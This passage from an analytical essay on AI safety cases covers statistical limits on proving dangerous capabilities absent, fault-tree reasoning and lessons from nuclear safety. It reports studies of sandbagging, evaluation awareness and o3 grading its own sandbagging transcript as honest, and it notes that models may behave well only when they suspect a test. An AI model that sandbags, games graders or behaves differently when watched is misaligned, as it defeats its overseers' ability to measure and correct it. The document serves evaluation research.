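The AI Security Institute distinguishes under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full capability, from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Better prompts and tools help with under-elicitation, but a sandbagging model may keep failing no matter how good the prompts and tools are.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found sandbagging among the covert behaviours of leading models. In one scenario, researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging another evaluation, and told it that discovery would stop the model from being deployed. In rare cases, o3 believed the claim that nobody could check its reasoning and graded the transcript as honest. Nobody had told o3 to deceive, but the researchers had built a situation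 in which deception was useful. They also don't think these models were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming.

To sandbag a hacking test, a model has to recognise the test and have some reason to fail it. Recognising the test is part of A. The reason could be G, though something in the prompt may be enough. So if the evidence on A is sound, a developer who relies on {A, C, M} has some extra support for the finding on C. A developer who relies on {H, C, M} has to show in some other way that the model was trying.

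Training the model on the task can bring out an ability it has been holding back, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only where there are training examples. Nobody can provide examples of vulnerabilities that humans haven't discovered. In their robotics case study, Barrett and colleagues add that possible sandbagging adds an unmeasurable error to every statement about the system's capabilities. Even their controls, such as checking the code the agent produces, depend on some assumption about capability, because a checker that catches clumsy sabotage may miss skilled sabotage.

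Tests of dispositions have a related problem, evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that training against scheming cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%, but also made both models more likely to mention that they were being tested. In counterfactual tests with o3, reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may appear only under observation.

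| Model | Share of test runs in which it said it was being evaluated |
|---|---|
| o3, before and after training against scheming | 2.3%, then 4.5% |
| o4-mini, before and after the same training | 0.9%, then 5.5% |
| An experimental OpenAI model, early and late in a reinforcement learning run | 2.0%, then 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a strict and a looser measure | 54%, 80% |

The last row comes from *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the same research given soon after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The OpenAI run in the third row contained no safety training, so evaluation awareness can grow as a by-product of making models more capable. All the figures are closer to minimum estimates, because they count only what models write in their reasoning and exclude cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

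Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and some models have misbehaved after correctly guessing that they were in one. But evaluators can't tell from good behaviour alone whether a model would behave the same way outside a test. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that reinforcement learning on production models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model believes its grader rewards. Fewer visible lapses could mean that a model is better aligned or that it has become better at guessing what the grader wants.

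### What a clean sheet proves

Suppose the tasks are sound and the model is trying, and it fails all n trials. If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A higher rate than the bound would have produced a clean sheet less than one time in twenty.

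| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single success makes this more expensive. To keep the bound at 1% with one success, testers need 473 trials instead of 299.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this into a formal test. A policy sets a threshold success rate, p₀. The burden of proof is on the claim of absence, so the test starts by assuming that the model's rate is at or above p₀. Testers may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if they see so few successes that the result would be very unlikely under that assumption. They also derive power curves, which give the chance that the test will clear a model whose true rate is below p₀. If p₀ is 1% and the test allows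 no successes in 299 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of being cleared.

Their second procedure uses a standard method called the sequential probability ratio test, in which testers look at the results as they come in and stop once they have enough. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and testers accept a 5% risk of clearing a model whose true rate is 1% and a 5% risk of failing to clear one whose true rate is 0.1%. They keep a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be at 0.1% to how probable they would be at 1%. Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. Testers stop and conclude that the rate is below the threshold if the ratio reaches 19, and stop without clearing the model if it falls to 1/19.

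In this example, the likelihood ratio reaches 19 after 326 trials if every trial fails, and each success adds about 254 trials to that number. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test needs about 390 trials on average, by the usual approximation, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The saving shrinks, and can disappear, when the true rate lies between the two rates being tested.

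They also applied their tools, which include corrections for testing several capabilities at once, to published results. Several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims imply. Zero successes on 50 tasks, for example, can't support a policy that requires a success rate below 1%, however good the tasks are.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change one's estimate of a model's harm rate. Suppose someone thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%, because the benchmark would probably produce few harmful answers or none at either rate.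 Kaur finds current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Running more prompts is one remedy, but improving the attack usually takes less effort. In Kaur's illustration, one failed attempt with an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. If an attack works on 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence. When a red team reports only its success rate against the model it tested, readers can't tell which kind of attack it used.

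These figures assume that the trials are independent, which may not hold for a model that recognises tests. If evaluators run 299 tests on a model that recognises 54% of them, and the recognised tests provide no evidence, 138 remain and the bound rises from 1% to 2.1%. If the model recognises 80%, the bound rises to 4.9%. If the model follows a single policy of behaving well whenever it suspects a test, extra trials mostly confirm that policy.

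### From test to deployment

The bound applies to the success rate on the test tasks, with the prompts, tools and surrounding software that the testers used. Kaur stresses that such a rate isn't a property of the model alone. If the rate in deployment could be ten times higher, a test bound of 1% supports a deployment bound of only 10%. The trials can't establish the right multiplier, which requires separate evidence about how the test resembles deployment. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows how much the surrounding software alone can matter.

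Even an accurate success rate can mislead if attackers can try repeatedly. At 1% per attempt, someone with 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success over 100 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.05%. Establishing that takes roughly 5,800 trials without a success.

Harmful tasks usually have several steps, so it matters how much progress a failure destroys. Suppose two steps each succeed one time in ten. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, he needs 100 runs on average. If he can keep the result of the first step, he needs about ten tries at each step, or twenty in all. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how many clean results certify a long campaign when evaluators start an agent from prepared states along a chain of such steps.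 Their guarantee covers attackers who adapt as they go, provided that no step is ever more likely to succeed in deployment than it was in the test. They state that the test doesn't check this condition.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most realistic test for K is to give people the model and see what they can do with it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should concentrate on such studies. The studies measure what they call harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

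Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The assessors didn't know which participants had used a language model.

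The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A higher share of participants with the models succeeded in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

This result doesn't show that K is absent, because a trial can fail to detect a difference that exists. So few people succeeded that this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also got further on 21 of the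 22 intermediate steps.

Whether the trial rules out K therefore depends on how much uplift K requires. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The whole interval lies below fivefold, so if K requires that much, the trial is fairly good evidence that K was absent for people and models like these. It does not rule out K if a twofold uplift is enough. A developer who wants to claim absence should set the required uplift before the trial.

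The trial also covers only part of K. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's wrong suggestions. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. They could switch between three companies' models, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of any one model. The result is also an average, but K requires only one malicious user whom the model helps enough, and among millions of users, that person may be more persistent than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

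Tests on a computer produced very different results. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who used these results as a proxy for K would probably conclude that K is present. The wet-lab trial is the better proxy because someone making a weapon has to do the work by hand, but it is slow and expensive, and its result was out of date within about a year.

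### When negative findings expire

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found a cause of the trial's result other than a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind that comes only with practice. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that this lack is what keeps novices from making a virus. If so, the result should hold as models improve, because better written instructions don't teach manual skill. One task, however, required only analysis: choosing the right fragments from a bank of seventeen pieces of DNA. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 participants in the language model group who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, but many of them had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right.

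According to the notebooks, only 33 of the 60 participants used the right fragments in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. However, the 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. The language models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

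They don't show that newer models would get more novices through the whole procedure. But part of the negative result depended on errors that have since disappeared, so that part no longer holds. The reason a model failed a test matters, because a failure caused by novices' lack of bench practice will probably last longer than one caused by the model's bad advice.

A finding can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Project Naptime changed GPT-4 Turbo's results by changing the software around it, and users get better at prompting. A time limit, such as the four months in DeepMind's scheming case, accounts for gradual change but not for a new tool that appears a week after the test. The developer therefore also needs a list of events that would trigger a new test.

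Developers often hope that precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one, will give them warning. If the precursor is absent, they assume the dangerous capability will stay absent for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between tests, and that a single advance could bring both at once. If the dangerous capability does depend on the precursor, a missing precursor is still fairly good evidence that the current model lacks that capability, but it is much weaker evidence about the next model.

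### Treating "not ruled out" as present

Some developers take precautions when they can neither establish nor rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level of security and misuse protection. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons-related threshold for that level, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In February 2026, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. It also restricted its work on Astra while it still could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

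In the tree, the rule sets every undecided prerequisite to 1. If Φ is still 0, the harm is ruled out whatever the undecided prerequisites turn out to be, because in a coherent tree removing a prerequisite can't bring about the harm. Suppose A and C are absent, M is present and K is undecided, but there is good evidence that the safeguards hold, so S is absent. With G, H and K all set to 1,

Φ = (1 ∧ (0 ∨ (0 ∧ 1))) ∨ (1 ∧ 1 ∧ 0) = 0

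and the developer doesn't need to know whether K is present. This is roughly what Anthropic did with ASL-3 for the misuse branch. It stopped relying on the absence of K and relied on the absence of S instead. The opposite rule, setting undecided prerequisites to 0, could declare a harm impossible merely because nobody had looked for it.

The main argument for the precaution is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and frustrate legitimate users, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. The rule also gives developers a reason to pay for good tests, since only good evidence that a prerequisite is absent lets them avoid the safeguards. It also lets them start preparing before they have proof. OpenAI moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to Critical in less than a month, and a company that had waited for proof would have started preparing that much later.

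However, filters meant to stop attackers also block biologists and people who defend computer networks, who may then turn to a model with weaker protections. The rule can also reduce a developer's incentive to test once it has accepted the safeguards, since a wet-lab trial would then change little. But the developer still needs to know how much help the model gives, because that determines how bad a safeguard failure would be.

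A more basic objection is that the rule is too broad if taken literally. If current tests can't rule out harmful capabilities in general, every capability is undecided in every model, and the rule applies equally to weak and strong models. In practice, developers apply it only once a model comes close to a threshold. For models further away, they accept imperfect evidence of absence, so they still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a generous threshold lets them avoid the precaution altogether.

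The decisions on Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were all about capabilities, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to G, which is harder to rule out and whose tests depend more on whether the model knows it is being watched. If developers also set G to 1, they could no longer use {G, M}, {G, K} or {G, S}. A model that could break into computers would then need controls that hold even if it is working against them. Anthropic's sabotage argument and Google DeepMind's framework still allow evidence about dispositions to count in a model's favour. That may be reasonable for current models, but it is more lenient than the standard OpenAI and Anthropic have applied to dangerous capabilities.

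## How doubts combine across several negative findings

A developer who counts every undecided or untested prerequisite as present, by setting it to 1, still depends on the remaining negative findings, none of which is certain. Suppose each leaves a residual doubt of 10%, meaning a 10% chance that a prerequisite reported absent is actually present. Suppose also that the doubts are independent, so that one wrong finding doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the residual doubt for a leaf like G, and real doubts would differ from leaf to leaf.

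### Sums and products

A path set prevents the harm only if all its members are absent, so one wrong finding is enough to break it. Write qᵢ for the residual doubt about prerequisite i. For any path set P,

Pr(some member of P is present) ≤ the sum of qᵢ over P

This holds whether or not the doubts are independent. If they are, the exact combined doubt is 1 minus the product of the (1 − qᵢ). A developer with findings only on G and M has a combined doubt of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and one with findings only on A, C and K has 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The sums, 20% and 30%, are slightly high because they count cases with two or more wrong findings more than once.

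Within a cut set, by contrast, the probabilities of independent doubts multiply, because a route is open only if all its prerequisites are present. If the negative findings on G and C each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the route {G, C} is open with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

To bound the probability of the harm itself, recall that every cut set shares a member with every path set. If the harm occurs, some cut set is complete, so every minimal path set has at least one present member. The harm is therefore no more probable than the failure of any single path set:

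Pr(harm) ≤ the smallest value, over all minimal path sets P, of Pr(some member of P is present)

A developer can find the best-supported path set, add up its doubts and report the sum as an upper bound on the harm's probability. Findings on other prerequisites can't raise that bound, and they may make the actual probability much lower. With findings on all six prerequisites, the best path sets are {G, M} and {G, K}, which both give a bound of 19%, but the actual probability is 2.1%.

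Marichal gives an exact formula for independent components. For harms, it adds the product for each minimal cut set, subtracts the product for the union of each pair, adds the product for each union of three, and so on. Here the three cut sets contribute 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021, the unions of pairs subtract 0.00021, and the union of all three adds 0.000001, giving 0.020791.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the six path sets understates the chance that all six fail, because the sets share members. A single wrong finding on G breaks two of them, and a wrong finding on C breaks the other four. The product is 0.19² × 0.271⁴, or about 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred.

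The findings are not equally valuable either. Starting from all six, a developer could leave one out and treat that prerequisite as present:

| Finding left out | Probability of the harm with the other five |
|---|---|
| A or H | 2.9% |
| C | 10.9% |
| M or K | 11.0% |
| G | 11.8% |

Leaving out A or H has little effect because their only route, {G, A, H}, would still have two members. Each of the other four belongs to a two-member route, so leaving it out makes that route depend on a single finding.

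These differences become large when the target is strict. To meet Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% with {G, M} alone, a developer can have at most about 0.05% doubt about each finding. With independent findings on all six, the developer can have up to 2.2% doubt about each. It is hard to imagine anyone reducing doubt about an unintended goal to 0.05%, though some evaluators might reduce doubt about a capability to 2.2%.

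Small doubts about individual findings matter much more in trees with many separate routes. In the earlier case of twenty routes, each needing its own pair of prerequisites, a minimal path set has twenty members. If each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 88%. Testing both prerequisites in every pair lowers the probability of the harm to 18%, but requires forty findings.

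### The price of a gate

The dispute over Google DeepMind's scheming case was about whether a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause harm, or only one of them. The evidence was the same on either view. If each negative finding leaves a 10% chance that the model has the ability, and these chances are independent, the probability of harm is 1% if the model needs both abilities and 19% if either is enough.

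On the third reading, a helpful deployment (I) can substitute for awareness, and weak oversight (W) can substitute for stealth. If nobody has examined I and W, they count as present, and the two findings on the model rule out nothing. If the developer also has negative findings on I and W, again with 10% doubt each, the probability is 0.19², or 3.6%. Halving the doubt about both abilities in the "either" case would lower the probability only from 19% to about 10%, so an argument about the gate can lower it more than a good deal of further testing.

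### Blocking every route twice

Nuclear engineers have a method, called top event prevention analysis, for choosing how much redundancy to pay for. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) traces it to 1988, when engineers had to decide which equipment at a waste-handling facility needed special treatment to support a licence. Robert Youngblood and Richard Worrell named the method in a 1995 paper. According to *Multiattribute Top Event Prevention Analysis* (Youngblood, 2024), David Blanchard "rescued" it from obscurity and, with Worrell, developed the commercial software it needs.

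The analyst starts with the minimal cut sets and sets a prevention level, the number of members that must be reliably prevented in each. At level 1, the results are the ordinary minimal path sets. Level 2 resembles the nuclear industry's single-failure criterion, under which one failure must not be enough to cause the accident. For each cut set, the analyst lists every way of reaching the required level, then joins these lists with "and", multiplies out and simplifies. In the example, level 2 gives

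((G ∧ A) ∨ (G ∧ H) ∨ (A ∧ H)) ∧ (G ∧ C) ∧ (M ∧ K)

where each letter now means that the developer has a finding of absence for that prerequisite. Since G and C have to be there anyway, the first bracket needs only one of A and H besides. The minimal solutions are {G, A, C, M, K} and {G, H, C, M, K}.

With findings on {G, A, C, M, K}, and H assumed present, any one finding can be wrong and the harm is still ruled out. If G is present, the findings on {A, C, K} still rule it out, and if C is present, those on {G, M} do. The harm is possible only if two findings on the same route are wrong: G and A, G and C, or M and K. Each pair has a 1% chance of both being wrong, and the total after allowing for overlaps is 2.9%, compared with 19% for {G, M} alone and 2.1% for all six findings. Five findings therefore give most of the reduction that redundancy can provide, and the sixth adds little.

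The rule extends to any number of errors. *Dependability Tests Selection Based on the Concept of Layered Networks* (Shchurov and Mařík, 2015) states it for computer networks, where each group of alternative components needs at least k + 1 members to tolerate any k simultaneous failures. For negative findings, the groups are the cut sets. To tolerate any k errors, each cut set needs at least k + 1 of its prerequisites tested and found absent.

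A developer of a public chatbot can't reach level 2 with this tree, because M is present and only K is left to block the route {M, K}. Adding safeguards (S, which is absent when the safeguards hold) changes the route to {M, K, S}, so that two blocks are possible. {G, A, C, K, S} can then replace {G, A, C, M, K} and leaves the same 2.9%. An inability argument and safeguards can therefore be worth combining even if neither would be convincing alone.

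### Two power plant studies

Counting blocks doesn't require estimating a probability. Youngblood and colleagues consider this an advantage in security, because they think estimates of an attack's likelihood can't support a credible assurance there. Equipment failures are roughly random and engineers have records of them, but an attacker chooses his target, possibly because of its weaknesses. The same applies to M, and to some extent to a model that is working against its testers.

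Two studies of nuclear plants show mixed results for the method. Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, asked which equipment inside a reactor's containment building the operators should certify to withstand heat, pressure and other harsh conditions during an accident. They required at least two low-probability failures in every cut set. From the more than 180,000 resulting prevention sets, each with over 400 members, they chose one that required certifying as little equipment as possible, 17 of about 50 groups. To test the choice, they assumed that the harsh conditions never caused certified equipment to fail but always disabled all other exposed equipment. The estimated frequency of core damage stayed within 10% of the original figure.

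They compared this with the usual practice of ranking events by importance measures, which score how much each event contributes to the total risk. The ranking selected 13 groups, and the core damage frequency in the same test was several times the original. An importance measure scores events one at a time, so a list of high scorers need not contain a complete path set. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, had already proposed using prevention analysis instead when writing safety cases, because importance scores can be hard to interpret.

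Level 2 did less well in the second study. In *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconeasa (2024) asked which circuit breakers in a hypothetical plant were worth protecting from a cyber attack. They added about 450 events in which an attack puts a breaker in the wrong position, which raised the number of minimal cut sets from 36,000 to 7.5 million. Level 2 selected 149 of those events to protect against. With the rest assumed certain to happen, core damage was still more than 30 times as frequent as in the original model. Protecting against ten more events, chosen by importance measures, brought the frequency to within a factor of three of the original.

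The number of findings that block a route doesn't show how strongly it is blocked. Two independent findings with a 40% doubt each leave a route open with probability 16%, whereas a single finding with a 1% doubt leaves it open with probability 1%. The sensible order is the one Blanchard and colleagues ended up with, which is to choose a set by counting and then put in whatever probabilities are available to see which routes still dominate. Their test assumed that an attack defeats every unprotected breaker, which they call extremely pessimistic. But it also made the optimistic assumption that protection always works, and they had not yet analysed failures with a common cause.

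### When the findings are wrong together

All the small figures above assume that errors in the findings are independent. If a single error makes all six findings wrong together with probability 0.1, and they are otherwise right, the probability of the harm is 10%. It would be the same with only the two findings on G and M, so the other four do not reduce it.

Youngblood and colleagues show why with a line of algebra. Suppose events A and B can each happen for a reason of their own or because of a shared cause X. Then

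(A′ ∨ X) ∧ (B′ ∨ X) = (A′ ∧ B′) ∨ X

where A′ and B′ are the separate causes. However many events a cut set has, X alone completes it if X can cause them all. They describe much of the work of risk analysis as a search for such links. Many older reactors had duplicate trains of identical equipment, which regulators accepted as protection against a single failure even though the same flaw could disable both trains.

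For AI tests, the obvious candidate for X is a model that recognises the tests and behaves accordingly. This could make every finding wrong except the one on M, which helps only with {M, K}. If X makes the findings on both G and C wrong, {G, C} is open no matter how carefully the developer has vetted its customers. The findings within each route therefore have to be independent of each other. For {G, C}, that might mean supporting the absence of G with evidence about how the developer trained the model, and the absence of C with hacking tests that involve further training on similar tasks.

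Errors can also be correlated across only some of the six findings. A model with an unintended goal has a reason to fail a hacking test on purpose, so the finding on C is least reliable when the finding on G is wrong. If C is present in half of those cases, {G, C} is open with probability 5%, five times what it would be if the doubts were independent.

The probability of the harm can exceed 10%. Suppose G and C are present together in 10% of cases, and M and K are present together in a different 10%. Each prerequisite still has a doubt of no more than 10%, but the harm now has a probability of 20%, which equals the bound from adding the doubts in {G, M}. A developer who knows nothing about how the errors are related can therefore claim no more from all six findings than from those two.

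Blanchard and Youngblood dealt with a milder version of this problem by grouping events. Heat and pressure affect everything in the containment building at once, so they assumed that identical components doing the same job would probably fail together. They put about 140 events into roughly 50 groups and treated each group as one event. An AI developer could do the same with findings that rest on a shared assumption. If the findings on G and C both assume that the model was unaware of the tests, they would count as one block against {G, C}, and the route would still need a second block.

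### Testing several absences at once

The more statistical tests a developer runs, the more likely it is that at least one gives a false result. The standard remedy is to make each test stricter. Whether a path set needs this remedy depends on when the developer chose it.

Suppose the developer announces in advance that it will rely on {A, C, K}, and that each prerequisite counts as present if the model's success rate on a suitable test is at least 1%. (This simplifies K, which needs a trial with people.) As before, a test is clean if 299 trials produce no successes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening when the prerequisite is present. The developer won't claim that all three prerequisites are absent unless all three tests are clean.

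No correction is needed here. The claim is false if at least one prerequisite is present, say C. To make the claim anyway, the developer would need a clean result on C, which happens at most 5% of the time, and clean results on the other two. The extra requirements cannot raise the chance of a false claim. The statistician Roger Berger set out this reasoning in 1982 for intersection-union tests. The reasoning doesn't require the three tests to be independent.

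If the true success rate for each of the three prerequisites is 0.1%, each test shows no successes 74% of the time, but all three do so only 41% of the time if the tests are independent. Most developers in that position would fail to establish a true claim. Adding trials under a rule that allows no successes makes a chance success more likely, so the developer needs a larger test that tolerates a few.

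The situation changes if the developer tests everything and then relies on whichever path set passes. For a public model, M is present, and a tree without safeguards has three minimal path sets available: {G, K}, {A, C, K} and {H, C, K}. Suppose, generously, that trials of this kind can test G too. Suppose also that G, A and H are all present at rates of 1%, while C and K are truly absent. The harm is possible because {G, A, H} is complete. But a false clean result on any one of G, A and H completes a path set, and with independent tests this happens about 14% of the time.

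The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, each test may have an error of only 5%/3, or about 1.67%. The required number of trials is the smallest n with 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0167, which is 408 instead of 299. For all five prerequisites, the total rises from 1,495 to 2,040. These extra trials, about a third more, are worth it to avoid a 14% error being reported as 5%. A developer who writes down its path set before testing doesn't need the correction. Rerunning failed tests until they pass creates the same problem as choosing among path sets after testing, and often a worse one, because nobody knows how many attempts there were.

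If the developer can choose among all six path sets, dividing by six would require 477 trials per test. Dividing by three is still enough for the claim that the harm is ruled out. The claim can be false only if every member of some minimal cut set is present. Whichever path set the developer picks shares a member with that cut set, so the test for that member must have wrongly found it absent. No minimal cut set here has more than three members, so at most three tests could produce this mistake. The developer needs to divide by six only if it also wants to guarantee that every member of the path set it names is absent.

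Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once, the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction. Such corrections are appropriate when a developer publishes a separate verdict on each capability and wants to limit the chance that any of them is false. Readers may rely on one verdict and ignore the rest, so each needs to be reliable on its own.

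### Error rates and residual doubts

Three tests that each have a 5% error rate can support a joint claim with a 5% error rate, even though residual doubts within a path set add. This is possible because error rate and residual doubt are different probabilities. A test's error rate is the chance of a clean result if the prerequisite is present. Residual doubt is the chance that the prerequisite is present given a clean result, and it depends on how likely the prerequisite was before the test.

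Take three prerequisites, each with an even chance of being present before testing, independently of the others. A present prerequisite passes its test 5% of the time and an absent one always passes. After a clean result, the doubt about one prerequisite is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.8%

After three clean results, the probability that at least one of the three things tested for is present is 1 − 0.952³ = 13.6%, slightly less than the sum of the three individual probabilities. But if at least one is present, the probability that all three tests come out clean is 2.3%, well within the 5% limit.

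Both figures are correct. Before any testing, the chance that all three prerequisites were absent was only one in eight, so the joint claim started out much less likely than any of its parts, and evidence of the same quality leaves it less certain. If each prerequisite had started with a 90% chance of being present, which may be realistic for a capability that developers are trying to build, the same test, with its 5% error rate, would leave a doubt of 31% after one clean result and 67% after three.

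## Unlisted routes and prerequisites whose absence does harm

With negative findings on all six prerequisites, a 2.1% probability of harm remains. That figure covers only the three routes in the tree, so it leaves out any route the analyst didn't think of. It also assumes coherence, meaning that adding a prerequisite never makes the harm less likely. More testing of the same six prerequisites can't show that the tree includes every route or that it is coherent.

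### What a new route does to a path set

Suppose someone discovers a new minimal cut set Q. A path set P of the old tree blocks all the old routes, so it remains a path set exactly when it shares a member with Q. For example, adding the direct hacking route {C, M} removed {G, K} from the list of path sets but left {G, M}, which shares M with the new route.

Larger path sets are generally more likely to block a newly discovered route. The six prerequisites form fifteen pairs, two of which, {G, C} and {M, K}, are already routes. If one of the other thirteen pairs turned out to be a route, {G, M} would not block it in six cases, and {A, C, K} would not block it in three. The five findings {G, A, C, M, K} would block it in all thirteen. But a new route may need only things outside the tree, and then no finding on the six prerequisites would block it.

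Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a route exists and is open, independently of everything else. The probability of the harm becomes

1 − (1 − 0.021)(1 − 0.05) = 7.0%

which is more than three times the original figure. The 5% is illustrative, like the 10% doubts, but it shows where further work would help most:

| Improvement | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Halve the doubt about all six prerequisites | 5.5% |
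| Halve the chance of an open unlisted route | 4.5% |
| Show that any unlisted route would also need G | 2.5% |

Perfect tests of all six prerequisites would still leave the 5% from unlisted routes. A developer with a target of 0.1% therefore has to argue that unlisted routes contribute less than 0.1%, and testing the listed prerequisites provides no evidence for that.

### Completeness in reactor safety

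In NASA's handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a success tree gives conditions that, if met, guarantee the harm will not occur. But a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic, so the guarantee does not extend to other faults.

Nuclear engineers argued about this in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees, together with event trees (which work forwards from an initial fault), to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible". The reviewers thought analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that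 they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. The 5% route in the example easily meets that standard.

The group had some evidence that the omissions were small. In the three years since the study, nobody had shown that a new accident sequence was important in this sense. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of unlisted major accidents might have appeared, but none had, with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give such high confidence about the sum of many known and unknown sequences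 in such a complex system.

The industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study could have underestimated the risk by less than a factor of four, and had probably overestimated it. The commission disavowed the study's executive summary, but according to an NRC history, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island rescued the work from irrelevance. A stuck valve let coolant escape, and operators misread what was happening. The study had already rated small coolant leaks and human error as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities didn't reflect this. The most famous accident of the period thus belonged to a class of routes the study had listed, and even a complete list is of little use if nobody acts on it.

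AI developers have a much weaker record to argue from. If a harm has not occurred in n independent deployments, the usual upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, so a developer would need about 3,000 such deployments to show from the record alone that the rate is below 0.1% per deployment. Developers replace their models every few months and give them new tools in between, so much of the record concerns systems that no longer exist.

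### Leveson's criticism of event chains

Analysts may also miss routes because they look only for chains of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson criticises models that explain accidents this way, including fault trees. She argues that analysts' choice of events is largely subjective, as is their decision about when to stop looking for earlier causes.

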